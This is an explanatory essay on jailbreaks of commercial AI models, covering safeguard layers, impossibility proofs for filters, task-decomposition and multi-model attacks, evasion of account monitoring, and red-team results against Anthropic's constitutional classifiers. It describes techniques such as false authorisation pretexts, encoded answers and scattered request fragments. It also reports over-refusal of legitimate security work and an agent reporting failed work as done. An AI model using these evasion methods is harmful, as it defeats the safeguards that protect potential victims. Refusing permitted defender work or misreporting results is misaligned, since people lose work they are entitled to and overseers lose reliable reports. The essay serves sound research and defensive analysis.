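# Jailbreaks of commercial AI models and the balance between attackers and defenders

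## What model safeguards are, and the argument that they favour attackers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies sell access to large language models, which are AI systems that answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The newest models are good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let intruders in, and at writing exploits, which are code that uses those flaws to break in. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), given the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

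The companies therefore use safeguards, meaning all the measures a provider takes to stop its model from helping with harmful work. Some attackers get past these safeguards, which also block some legitimate security work. A number of security researchers now argue that safeguards hurt defenders more than attackers. "Defender" here means anyone doing authorised security work, such as incident responders who investigate break-ins, penetration testers whom companies hire to attack their own networks, and researchers who look for vulnerabilities so that somebody can fix them.

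### Why security requests are hard to sort

A request is dual-use when its answer helps both attackers and defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Scale AI, gives the example of a question about how a persistence mechanism works, meaning how a piece of malware stays on a machine. An analyst who has found the malware on a server needs the answer, as does someone writing new malware, and both will phrase the question in much the same way.

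Anthropic, in a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
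| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably an error |

Most of the trouble comes from the second row. Penetration testing is an ordinary paid profession, and Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The code shows neither, and users can lie about both. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in May 2026, describes how researchers at the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a network by telling it that they were testing the network's defences. If Anthropic stopped this from working, it might also shut out companies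 that really were testing their own defences.

### One request on its way through a commercial model

Suppose a penetration tester gives a model part of a client's program and asks it to find a vulnerability and write an exploit to prove that the flaw is real. Several safeguards could stop the tester from getting a useful answer. Providers run some of them at the same time, but they are easiest to explain one by one.

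The first is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. During development, the company trains the model on thousands of requests that it should not answer, and the model learns to recognise similar ones. The method only partly works. On OpenAI's set of prompts built to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, with no other safeguard switched on. Astra also declines a wider range of dual-use work on accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

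The next safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and blocks those it scores as dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a message is about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, and passes anything it flags to a slower, more capable model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner.

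The safety reasoner compares the model's answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk part of the list. For some uses, OpenAI adds another classifier that tracks numerical patterns inside the model as it writes. If these resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a second check has cleared it. On Fable 5, the tester would probably get no exploit at this stage. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the user receives a notice of the block, and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, takes over the request.

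Later monitoring looks for what no single message reveals. An attacker can split a harmful job into parts that each look harmless, a method that goes by the name of task decomposition, and spread them over several sessions, accounts or products. To find such patterns a provider has to keep records, and CyberScoop reports that Anthropic holds all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days. (Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to selected partners.)

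The last layer is action against the account. If our tester keeps asking for chains of exploits, OpenAI's systems may escalate the account to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human one. The company can then add monitoring, tighten the blocking, restrict access to the cyber capabilities or ban the user. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists repeated violations of the usage policy among its grounds for a ban and offers an appeal form. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is coarse when so much of the work is dual-use. For people who do such work, both companies run verified access programmes, which loosen safeguards once the provider has checked who the users are and what they do. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes one.

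### Errors, jailbreaks and models without a gatekeeper

A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Providers deliberately accept more false positives to get fewer false negatives. Anthropic, for example, sets its classifiers to block a range of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger on Fable 5 than on any earlier model.

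To users, the margin can look arbitrary. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to pick out interesting patterns in some new configuration options for git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Claude Code returned an error message about prohibited cyber content. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a handover to the weaker model. That figure averages over all customers, many of whom never do security work, and handovers could be far more common among people who do it all day.

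A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the safety margin, which are blocked as a precaution but are probably harmless. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful task. Providers most fear universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of harmful tasks with a single technique, so the attacker does not need a new one for each request.

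However broad a jailbreak is, it is dangerous only if the unblocked model can do something that the attacker could not do already. Anthropic calls this difference capability gain and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could find it then. The same output from a jailbroken model today scores zero, because every scanner now detects the vulnerability.

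Providers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system in order to find its weaknesses before hostile ones do.

These layers offer little protection on an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download and run. Because users can run the model themselves, the developer can't monitor their use or ban their accounts. The download includes the developer's refusal training, but users can remove it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that removing it was very complicated a year earlier and that now "you can just do it from your phone".

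### The argument that safeguards favour attackers

With these terms in hand the argument is short.

1. Determined attackers get past the safeguards.
2. Attackers who do not get past them can use another model.
3. Providers refuse defenders legitimate work.
4. Defenders find it harder than attackers to switch to another model.

So safeguards cost defenders more than they cost attackers.

Three parties have drawn versions of this conclusion in 2026. Campbell and colleagues conclude that attackers with unaligned tools (models without refusal training) face no constraint while defenders on commercial models lose capability, which "inverts the intended security benefit". *The Safety Penalty*, from the network company Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, argues that every refusal takes time from defenders and none from the adversary. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security,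 writes in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that restricting such models harms defence "while doing nothing to impede attackers".

These writers have different targets, and none of them calls for an end to safeguards. In June 2026, Moussouris opposed the US government's export controls on Fable 5, which had led Anthropic to withdraw the model, and any attempt to close the bypass that prompted them. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she found the bypass easy but still judged the model's value to defenders to be greater than the risk. Campbell and colleagues want safeguards that respond to intent. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* objects only to guardrails whose settings belong to an outside provider. These views support the claim that present safeguards are poorly targeted, but the four premises don't establish the much stronger claim that the world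 would be safer with none. The premises make it plausible that attackers lose little and that defenders lose something. Showing a net harm would require weighing an analyst's lost hour against an exploit that an attacker failed to obtain, and the premises contain no common measure for the two.

Providers largely accept the first premise. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this type. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also heads the security start-up Gray Swan AI, told the New York Times that determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". The dispute is over how often it takes so little effort, and how much harm can follow. Red-team experiments can measure the effort, though they may understate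 what an outsider would need, because the private firms that tested Astra could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked them. Recovered logs and threat reports show what real attackers did, but only for the few who left a record.

On the second premise, Cisco Talos argues that attackers don't need to jailbreak anything, because capable open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have far fewer restrictions. It reports that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own machines after providers banned them. Whether these groups lost capability by switching depends on how open-weight models compare with the best commercial ones. Talos says open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and if so, attackers who have to use another model do lose some capability. Only testing both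 kinds of model on the same tasks can settle this, and the results go out of date with each new release.

Evidence for the third premise comes from counts of refusals and from single cases. Campbell and colleagues, for example, counted refusals in the records of a student cyber-defence competition, and a commercial model refused forensic requests from the AI company Hugging Face during a break-in in July 2026. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. Counts of refusals don't measure how much each refusal hurts defenders. Talos argues that it may hurt them a good deal, because an intruder has to stay unseen at every step while a defender needs to notice only once, and a stalled investigation loses that advantage. Campbell and colleagues add that a person can rephrase a refused question, whereas an automated security agent may fail and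 report the job as done.

The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. Talos cites expensive, scarce hardware and a lack of specialists in most security teams, while Campbell and colleagues cite the constraints that organisations put on their staff. These claims are plausible, but they are testimony, and nobody in this debate has measured how long attackers and defenders take to switch models. The fourth premise is also in some tension with the second, because defenders can download the same models as attackers. Talos describes a set-up in which a gateway reroutes refused requests to a smaller unrestricted model, at little initial cost. The remaining asymmetry may be mostly about timing, because attackers can take their time choosing a model while incident responders discover a refusal in the middle of an incident.

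### The opposing case

Safeguards can be useful even if some people get around them. A model will refuse someone with no jailbreaking skill who asks outright for ransomware, and that person would have gained the most from its help, since an expert could write the ransomware unaided. Unskilled people can copy the jailbreaks that circulate freely online, but people who discover jailbreaks keep some of them secret so that the companies won't block them. A trial that gave a model to some novices and not to others would measure how much novices gain from it.

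For more skilled attackers, the claim is that safeguards increase the effort a jailbreak takes. Anthropic describes successful jailbreaks of its classifiers as "very costly and high-effort to produce", and OpenAI aims to make finding a universal jailbreak take considerable time and effort. Both companies are assessing their own products, so outside red-team results are stronger evidence than either statement.

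Safeguards may also give defenders time. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable and Mythos "within months". She argues that this makes restriction futile, but it also implies a lag, during which defenders with access to the stronger model can find and repair flaws that attackers cannot yet find for themselves. How much this helps depends on how many defenders the safeguards turn away.

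Finally, an attacker who uses a commercial model works on the provider's computers, where the provider can monitor them. Anthropic discovered through monitoring that a Chinese state-sponsored team had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. If the team had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no activity to monitor. According to the New York Times article, monitoring is difficult because providers have to follow an enormous volume of activity and are wary of barring legitimate users. In this case, Anthropic discovered the team after it had already put Claude to work. Published threat reports show that monitoring sometimes succeeds, but they cover only the attackers a provider noticed, so they can't show how often it succeeds.

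## Theory: why a filter cannot be both strict and selective

A strict filter stops nearly every harmful request, and a selective one allows nearly every legitimate request. Providers want their refusal training and safety classifiers to do both, but in cybersecurity this is only partly possible. Better engineering can reduce some of the errors. Others would remain even with a better classifier, because the text of a request often doesn't contain the facts that make it harmful or harmless.

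### What the text of a request leaves out

The missing facts are mainly who is asking, who authorised the work and whose system it is, and users can lie about all three. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes, and these facts matter more for some classes than for others. They matter little for benign work such as log analysis, patching or disaster planning, which is hard to abuse. They also matter little for the prohibited class, because help with ransomware, for example, is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but it blocks them anyway because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

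Anthropic says that dual-use activities such as penetration testing are high-risk "precisely because they are designed to emulate malicious activity". A good penetration test resembles an attack, and the tester's requests to a model resemble an attacker's.

The same request to check a program for flaws can be low-risk or high-risk, depending on what flaws the code contains and whether other models or tools can already find them. The classifier does not have either piece of information when the request arrives, and the second can change from month to month.

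*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows that models relying on stated purpose instead can give different answers to requests for the same actions. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI security firm Irregular, asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that probably held passwords, download them and clear the activity logs. All three models refused one version of the request and complied with another that differed only in its introductory text.

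One proposed remedy is to ignore the user's stated purpose and judge the technical content of the request. Security experts rate each request on how much of an attack it would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. A request to scan a private codebase for common flaws contributes little to an attack. If the request also asks for an exploit, it contributes meaningfully, and if it adds a search for targets to run the exploit against, it automates most of the attack. A provider can then base its rules on these ratings, for example by allowing only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

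This would be an improvement because it would remove the reward for a good cover story, but it would not help an authorised tester whose request has the same content as a criminal's. It would also discard some useful evidence. Hardly anyone announces a crime they aren't planning, so a provider can learn more from an openly malicious introduction than from an innocent one. Linder and colleagues accept that content alone is not enough. Their experts disagreed about some ratings, and the paper suggests giving more permissive access to users who have verified their identity.

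### The blocking threshold

A classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the provider chooses. If malicious requests always scored higher than legitimate ones, a threshold between the two groups would separate them without error. In dual-use work their scores overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more malicious requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. Anthropic's safety margin comes from setting this threshold low. A better classifier shrinks the overlap, but one that reads only the wording will give a malicious request and a legitimate one the same score if they are worded identically.

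The damage from false positives depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones will block 950 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones. Under 2% of the blocked requests are malicious, even though the classifier is right about 95% of the requests in each group.

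The next table varies the threshold and then the share of malicious requests. All of its numbers belong to the same illustration.

| Malicious share | Threshold | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Looser (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 800 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 950 of 1,000 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
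| 0.1% | Stricter (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 15%) | 990 of 1,000 | 149,850 | 0.7% |
| 1% | Middle | 9,500 of 10,000 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 10% | Middle | 95,000 of 100,000 | 45,000 | 68% |

As a filter gets stricter, it blocks more legitimate requests for each additional malicious one it stops. Moving from the looser to the middle threshold stops 150 more malicious requests and blocks 39,960 more legitimate ones, a ratio of about 270 to one. Between the middle and stricter thresholds, the ratio is about 2,500 to one. These ratios depend on the error rates chosen here, but some increase is normal because attackers are rarer among the lower-scoring requests that a stricter filter blocks.

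The share of requests that are malicious matters just as much. At the middle threshold, half of all blocks are correct when that share is 5%. The share is hard to measure because a provider can count only the attackers it recognises. It surely differs between kinds of request, since people who ask for working ransomware are much more likely to be criminals than people who ask for help with a log file. This is a good reason to sort requests into classes and treat each class differently.

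The classifier may still do more good than harm despite the 2% figure. At the middle threshold it blocks about 53 legitimate requests for each malicious one, so it is worth having if stopping one malicious request matters more than avoiding 53 interruptions. This is quite possible because, as Linder and colleagues point out, a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the total harm, whereas the benefits to defenders are spread over many users. However, blocking a request doesn't necessarily prevent an attack, since the attacker can try again.

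### Many tries and many steps

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of malicious requests and an attacker tries the same request ten times. If the tries are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the attacker has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

If a defender's job has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of finishing without a block is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The attacker in this example needs only one success in ten tries, while the defender needs all ten steps to succeed. This is the simplest mathematical case for the claim that imperfect filters favour attackers.

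The comparison is unfair to the filter, though, because it sets a one-step attack against a ten-step defence. Many attacks also have several steps, and the attacker has to get past the filter at each one where the model's help is both necessary and likely to trigger a block. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, give the general formula. If the tries at one step have chances a₁, a₂ and so on of getting through, the chance of passing that step is

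1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

and the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of these figures over all the steps. With a 5% chance per try and ten steps, an attacker who tries each step once succeeds about once in ten trillion attacks. Ten tries per step raise this to about one in 9,000, fifty to 45% and a hundred to 94%. Retrying also helps defenders, and far more cheaply. If the defender in the example can repeat each blocked step just once, the chance of finishing the job rises from 60% to almost 98%.

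On these assumptions, a filter hinders a ten-step attacker much more than a ten-step defender. This result depends mostly on the assumption of independence, which fails in several ways.

A classifier that has blocked a request will probably block a near copy for the same reason, which helps the provider. In the extreme case, where the outcome depends only on what the attacker wants, not on how they phrase it, ten tries have the same 5% chance of success as one. Repeated tries also leave a record. An attacker with a 5% chance per try needs twenty tries per step on average, so a ten-step attack would leave about 190 blocked requests, which should be conspicuous if they all come from one account.

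Other failures help the attacker. People who get blocked learn from it and change their wording, so a later try may have a better chance than the first. A jailbreak that works at one step may also work at the next. Anthropic gives this as a reason to rate broad jailbreaks as more severe, since a technique that covers many tasks is more likely to cover every step of an attack. An attacker with a universal jailbreak has to get past the filter's defenses only once, so the chance of success is no longer the product of many small probabilities.

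For defenders, too, wrongful blocks probably cluster by subject. A programmer who rarely touches security may never get one, while someone who analyzes malware all day gets them repeatedly. Clustering means that more than 60% of ten-step jobs finish without a block, because the blocks fall on fewer people. But when those people try again, the second try often fails for the same reason as the first, so the 98% figure doesn't apply to them.

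Repetition helps attackers who have a reusable technique or many accounts and hurts defenders whose specialist work looks like an attack, but it doesn't favour either side by itself.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

The arithmetic above takes the error rates as given. Two groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that no filter can bring them close to zero.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem says that no general method can correctly answer, for every possible program, a non-trivial yes-or-no question about what the program does. Whether a program is malware is such a question. A filter that decides which code a model may read or write therefore can't be right about every program.

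The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter must fail. Antivirus companies have worked under the same limit for decades, and their products still catch a great deal of malware, though they make errors, particularly on malware written to evade them.

The paper's next proof does apply to real machines. Suppose a model can write its answer in a code the user can reverse, and the filter examines only the answer. A harmful answer in code is as harmful as the original, since the user can decode it. But any innocent-looking string stands for a forbidden one in some code. If the filter has no information about which code the user is using, it can't clear any string as safe, so to be consistent it has to allow every answer or none.

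This proof applies only to filters that see just the output. The user has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that also reads the prompt can look for that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues agree that the strict result doesn't cover such a filter, though Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if the instruction is itself a program. A provider can also block text that looks encoded, but this makes work harder for people with good reasons to use encoded text, such as malware analysts.

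In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that read the prompt. Their argument assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. Providers have good reason to build such filters, because a filter as large as the model would be expensive to run and might itself need a filter.

The construction starts from the fact that any innocent message involves many arbitrary choices of wording. An attacker's program can let an encrypted request determine these choices instead of chance. Good encryption looks like random noise, so the resulting message is indistinguishable from an innocent one. The key to the encryption sits inside a time-lock puzzle, a mathematical problem that takes a fixed amount of work to solve. The usual version asks for

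r^(2^t) mod n

which means starting with a number r, squaring it t times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do all t squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The attacker picks a t that the model has time for and the filter doesn't. The model then solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it, and the filter can't distinguish the message from harmless text.

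The proof shows that at least one model exists for which no fast outside filter works. Ball and colleagues construct that model specially, giving it the ability and the tendency to decode hidden messages, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that security researchers have dismissed contrived weaknesses before, and cite the 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum through a flaw that had seemed a theoretical curiosity. The warning is fair, but a single precedent doesn't make this weakness likely in a commercial model.

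They also prove a result about filters on answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies to answers whose harmfulness is hard to assess, such as a complicated business plan with a discriminatory side effect. In cybersecurity, however, the difficulty is usually that the filter cannot determine what the user will do with a working exploit, even if it easily recognises one.

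Neither paper rules out defences that monitor the model's internal workings. The filters in Ball and colleagues' proof have no access to those workings when they screen a request, whereas a classifier OpenAI uses on Astra tracks internal patterns as the model writes. Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that such filters cannot achieve safety. A provider doesn't need a guarantee to make attacks rarer and harder to carry out.

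### Splitting a task into harmless parts

Task decomposition is simpler than encryption because the user doesn't have to disguise any message. Glukhov and colleagues call the method a mosaic prompt and use ransomware as their example. The program's individual functions can be harmless, so a user can request them in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. A filter that judges each answer separately can assess every one correctly and still let the user obtain the malware.

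In the most extreme version, a user can extract any forbidden text through a filter that permits only two different answers. The user makes one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1, and gets the text bit by bit. This version is theoretical, and a provider could block the strange instructions it requires. The paper points out that the ordinary version is limited too, because the attacker has to know how the parts fit together, and someone who knows that may not need much help.

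A second model can supply some of the missing skill. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many malicious tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. An attacker can give the hard parts to a strong model with good safeguards and the easy parts to a weak model that rarely refuses. The strong model never produces anything malicious, so the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak it.

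The test used 100 programming problems, each with three possible security flaws. An attempt succeeded if the program worked and contained the chosen flaw. An attacker might slip such a program into a public software project and exploit it later. In the combined attack, the strong model wrote the program without being told about the flaw, and the weak model then edited it to add the flaw.

| Weak model | Weak model alone (single prompt) | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
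|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded 0% of the time because it nearly always refused. When Jones and colleagues had each weak model do both parts of the job itself, it succeeded at most 17% of the time, so the gain came from combining the models, not just from splitting the task. In a harder test, writing hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% alone to 22% with help from Claude 3 Opus.

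The jump from 2% to 43% is the largest in the vulnerable-code test, where the same method added only six points for Mixtral. All of these models are now old, the tasks were synthetic, and GPT-4 judged the results. The experiment shows that the method can work and that the benefit varies a lot with the pair of models, but not how much an attacker would gain today. A modern open-weight model can do much more of the hard work itself, so an attacker has less need for the commercial model on easy tasks but gains more from combining the two on difficult ones.

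A provider could try to limit how much dangerous information leaks out over many harmless answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, work out what this would cost. They measure a leak by how much more confident an attacker becomes in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If p is the attacker's confidence before the conversation and q the confidence afterwards, the leak is

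q × log(q ÷ p)

An attacker who starts with a one-in-four guess gains about 1.15 units (using natural logarithms) by becoming 90% sure, but only about 0.05 by becoming 30% sure.

The paper then proves that if each answer can leak at most ε, k answers can leak k × ε, plus a further amount if the answers depend on one another. A provider that wants to cap the total must therefore make ε smaller as the number of questions grows. It can do this by withholding answers at random. Suppose, for example, that the provider will tolerate a total leak of 0.5 units over ten questions, and that the worst possible answer leaks 0.5 units by itself. Each answer may then leak only 0.05 units on average, so the system can answer only one question in ten. Honest users who ask the same questions are also answered only one time in ten, because the system can't tell them apart from attackers.

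Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general form of this trade-off for any method that guarantees a cap on the leakage of harmful information. The model loses the most usefulness on subjects where honest users want the same knowledge as attackers, but it can stay useful on others. In cybersecurity, most of this loss falls on defenders. As with the other proofs, the trade-off applies to guarantees, so a provider that accepts some leakage can refuse far fewer requests.

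They also compared decomposition with a standard automated jailbreak on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, with filters on both the prompts and the answers. Decomposition extracted more information in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. It also set off the filters less often. With one of the attacking models, decomposition triggered an average of 0.34 warnings per attack on the biology questions, against 1.15 for the jailbreak.

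### Monitoring conversations and accounts

The natural reply is to stop judging messages one at a time. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, because security engineers are used to managing problems they can't solve completely.

Reading the whole conversation helps monitors detect harmful tasks that an attacker has split across messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors that see everything so far with monitors that see only the latest message on such tasks. It measures the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the whole conversation improved this figure for all nine models that ran both versions, by between 0.033 and 0.089. Google's Gemma rose from 0.909 to 0.961. The monitors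 that saw only the latest message already did fairly well, which suggests that many split-up tasks still contain recognisable pieces.

An attacker can respond by opening a new conversation for each part. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore tests a monitor that looks for suspicious clusters across separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but decomposition attacks often still succeeded. They also outperformed the best jailbreaks in the study.

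An attacker can also spread requests across several accounts. Sun and colleagues examine the case where the provider can't link those accounts. If three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program, they could belong to three programmers who have never met or to one attacker who will combine the answers. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so even a perfect monitor that could see every request ever sent would have to treat them alike.

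For an attacker who makes one attempt, they derive the best result that any monitor can achieve when legitimate and malicious requests for the same parts look alike:

attack success = 1 − B ÷ D

B is the number of legitimate requests that the provider is willing to block, and D is the number that it would have to block to stop every attack. Blocking one necessary part stops an attack, so D counts only the part of each task that can be blocked with the fewest legitimate requests lost. The test set has 91 harmful programming tasks with 365 parts in total. If each part has one matching legitimate request, stopping every attack means blocking 91 of the 365 legitimate requests, or about 25%. By the same formula, a provider that blocks only 1% of the 365 would leave attackers with a success rate of about 96%.

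The prospects are better if honest users come back to the same accounts and attackers arrive on new ones, because a provider can then withhold certain parts from unfamiliar accounts and stop attacks with little downside. This works only while attackers can't keep retrying. An attacker learns from each block what fails, but the provider doesn't learn whether the block was correct. In the experiments, an attacking program that chose its approach by trial and error, using only whether each request got through, reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for a program that stuck to one approach.

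Sun and colleagues also tested ten monitoring policies on the same tasks, along with 11,393 legitimate requests for the same parts. They set limits on blocking of 1% for those requests and 0.5% for unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit.

These results depend on the demanding assumption that an attacker can keep obtaining accounts that the provider can't connect by payment details, timing, network address or anything else. The researchers also built the test so that nothing in the wording would distinguish an attacker's request from a legitimate one, and real attackers may be less careful. Splitting a task into parts also doesn't always work. When an unrestricted open-weight model divided up each of 491 candidate tasks and sent each part to a commercial model once, 262 of the tasks yielded a working program. Real attackers do use decomposition,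 though, and Linder and colleagues cite the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic uncovered as an example.

In the study, a hypothetical monitor that knew which accounts were pooling their answers could stop every attack without blocking any legitimate requests. But no analysis of the requests can reveal who is working together if the accounts are truly unlinkable. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend reliable links between accounts and identities, a real cost for opening new accounts, proof of authorisation for particular work, or control over how users can run the code they receive. Stronger identity checks, however, reduce privacy and access for honest users.

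## Red-team experiments: how much effort it takes to break safeguards

The impossibility proofs rule out a perfect filter, but only experiments can show how much work it takes to beat a real one. Red-team researchers record how long skilled attackers need, how many forbidden requests a single technique unblocks and how good the model's answers are.

Most published measurements concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help with these. In cybersecurity, legitimate and malicious requests overlap much more, so a safeguard that does well on CBRN questions may do worse there.

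### Classifiers trained on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains safety classifiers from a list of written rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules list forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates these examples, rewords them and inserts them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise disguised forbidden content. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

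The 2025 system has two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to test a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. They had to get answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts, and an answer counted if it scored at least half the average for an unguarded model. Participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours. No report answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. No report answered more than five in as much detail as an unguarded model.

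Partial success like this is much less useful to an attacker than it sounds. Sharma and colleagues assume, for illustration, that an attacker gets a detailed answer at 60% of the steps in a long process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would remove this obstacle, which is why the bounty was for universal jailbreaks.

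The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. On a large collection of jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. However, the researchers had assembled those attempts in advance, from published techniques and some new ones of their own. In the 2025 experiments, human red-teamers attacked only the prototype.

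The researchers also estimated what each layer contributes by running a random sample of the participants' prompts through several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers to people who were trying hard to get them.

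### What the second version improved

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people eventually found four universal jailbreaks against the two-classifier design after Anthropic had set it to refuse very little ordinary traffic. Each jailbreak got the model to answer all eight test questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and finding one took 27 hours on average.

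Two types of attack worked. In one, the attacker scattered fragments of a forbidden request through harmless material, and the prompt classifier missed it. In the other, the model wrote its answer in coded or figurative language, and the answer classifier missed it because it checked only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues proved that filters on answers alone have this weakness. In response, Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt.

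The exchange classifier was harder to beat but cost about 50% more to run, so the researchers looked for a cheap way to decide which exchanges needed its attention. Their final system starts with a linear probe, which uses numbers that the model computes anyway as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

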